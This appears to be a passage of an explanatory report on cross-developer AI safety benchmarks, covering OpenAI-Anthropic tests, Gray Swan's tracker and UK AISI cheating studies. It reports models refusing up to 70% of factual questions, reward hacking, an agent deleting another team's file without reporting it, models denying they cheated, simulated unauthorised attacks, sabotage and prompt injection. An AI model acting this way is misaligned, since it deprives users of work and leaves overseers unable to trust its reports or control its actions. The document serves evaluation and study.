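| Resisting harmful requests in disguise (OpenAI) | o3 and o4-mini scored higher than the Claude models | Most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader |
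| Getting facts right without web access (OpenAI) | The Claude models made fewer false statements | They refused up to 70% of the questions |
| Deception in 13 invented scenarios (OpenAI) | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates | Most scenarios were built to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |
| Helping with simulated crimes (Anthropic) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more than o3 or the Claude models | Claude models did much of the scoring |
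| Secret sabotage (Anthropic) | The Claude models succeeded most often | They were also better at long tasks in general |

Refusals distort comparisons because a model that doesn't answer can't be wrong. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 50 wrong, while another answers only 30 of the same questions and gets 15 wrong. The second makes far fewer false statements, but both are right half the time when they answer. OpenAI found something close to this on one of its two factual tests, where the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. Which model is better depends on how much trouble a refusal causes. The bank can pass a refused case to a loan officer, so it might well prefer the cautious model.

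The grading errors show how a judge can penalise a style of answering. In one test, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which advised using lawful criteria such as income and rental history and treating every applicant equally. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models, which more often redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing. OpenAI's staff discovered the problem only by reading many of the replies themselves.

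The arrangement of the prompt also affected the results. OpenAI's API has a separate message for the developer's instructions, which Anthropic's did not have. To treat the models alike, OpenAI left this message out of a test in which users tried to talk a mathematics tutor into giving away answers. When the testers put it back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. The equal set-up therefore differed from the one an OpenAI customer would probably use. Most of Anthropic's tests had a similar problem. They ran the models in text-based set-ups that didn't follow OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage.

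Even a correct score may not show the reason for a result. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 sometimes resisted harmful requests in Guarani and other less widely used languages, apparently because they didn't understand them. A later model that understood Guarani better might do worse on the same test. In the tutoring test, a company that chose between the two best models by total score would miss that they failed in different ways. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority but accepted claims that the rules had changed, while o3 did roughly the opposite.

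VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that the companies thought such tests would help businesses choose between models. But OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, since the scenarios were deliberately difficult and the comparisons inexact. The exercise was probably more useful to the developers, because each saw its models in situations its own staff hadn't thought of.

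### Gray Swan's tracker

Companies that don't build the leading models have also begun to run common tests. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to satisfy a scoring system instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

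Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
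| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the top and bottom of this table, but the order near the top is much less certain. A model that cheated on only one of the 25 scenarios would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on that scenario, and 4% if it cheated in all of them. The whole gap between Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and repeating the same 25 scenarios more often would do little to show how the model behaves in others.

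The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's score, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The ranking of models also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The bank might care more about that result than about cheating if its model reads documents from applicants.

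Readers also need to look at how each benchmark counts failures. For requests about chemical weapons, Gray Swan publishes the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried 15 times would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986¹⁵). Real attackers learn from their failures and might do better. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. This avoids one weakness of the 2025 exchange, where testers reused prompts that had worked against a particular company's models.

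Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, potentially including the ones it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is also working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. None of this shows that Gray Swan favours anyone, and Nvidia's models did badly in the cheating test. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment, so outsiders can check the averages. But it keeps the test items private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't rerun the tests.

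### Tests by a government institute

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared cheating across developers by testing five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The newsletter writer scenarica, in *the purchasable half*, gives the cheating rates for four of the models, each from 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

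With that many runs, the margin of error on each rate is about 2.5 to 3 points, and wider if many runs repeat the same task. The results are good evidence that GPT-5.4 cheated more often than Mythos Preview on these tasks, but they don't show a clear difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, so a monitor that relied on reading it would have had nothing to check in those cases.

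Other AISI work has compared several models from one developer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests in which a language model simulated the computers and networks that Astra was working with. Astra attacked targets without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. To measure what Astra would attempt, the testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI did the same in a later test of hacking ability, reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which cautions that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards in place, as in public use.

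Two months after the simulated attacks, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have improved the model's behaviour, or the two tests may measure different things. Finding out which would require running both tests on both versions.

Counts of real incidents are an even worse basis for a ranking. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that publishes more about its own failures will have more entries on such a list, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

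### From a ranking to the bank's own system

A common test can show that one model cheated more than another with the same tools and instructions, but not why. The model that cheated less may have been trained differently, refused more tasks or recognised the test. The best-ranked model may also still be unsafe to use. If a model that cheated on 0.8% of test tasks did so at the same rate in a company's own work, it would cheat about 80 times in 10,000 tasks.

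There is little reason to expect a model's rate of cheating in single-agent tests to stay the same when it works in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, as did 34% of those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that scores well when tested alone could therefore cheat far more when a company deploys it in a team of agents.

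People disagree about how much low-stakes cheating matters. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that it is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026, which Faisal summarises, gives this view some support, because models that had learned to cheat in training went on to show more serious misalignment. But the research is about what cheating in training can lead to, and it doesn't follow that a model with an 8% score is ten times as dangerous as one with 0.8%.

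The bank can run a small common test in its own system. A useful method, from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), is to build a detectable shortcut into each task so that a program can record whether the agent takes it. This avoids relying on human inspection or a model judge, either of which can be wrong about what counts as cheating, but it detects only the shortcuts the tester planned for.

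For example, the bank could remove the payslip and every mention of income from 300 old applications, and have its software reject any form with an empty income field. The honest response is to ask for the payslip. A model that fills in a figure has invented it, and a program can count how often that happens. The bank can test each model on its shortlist with the same 300 applications and the instructions and software it really uses. If a model invents no figures in this test, the true rate at which it invents them on similar applications is probably below about 1%.
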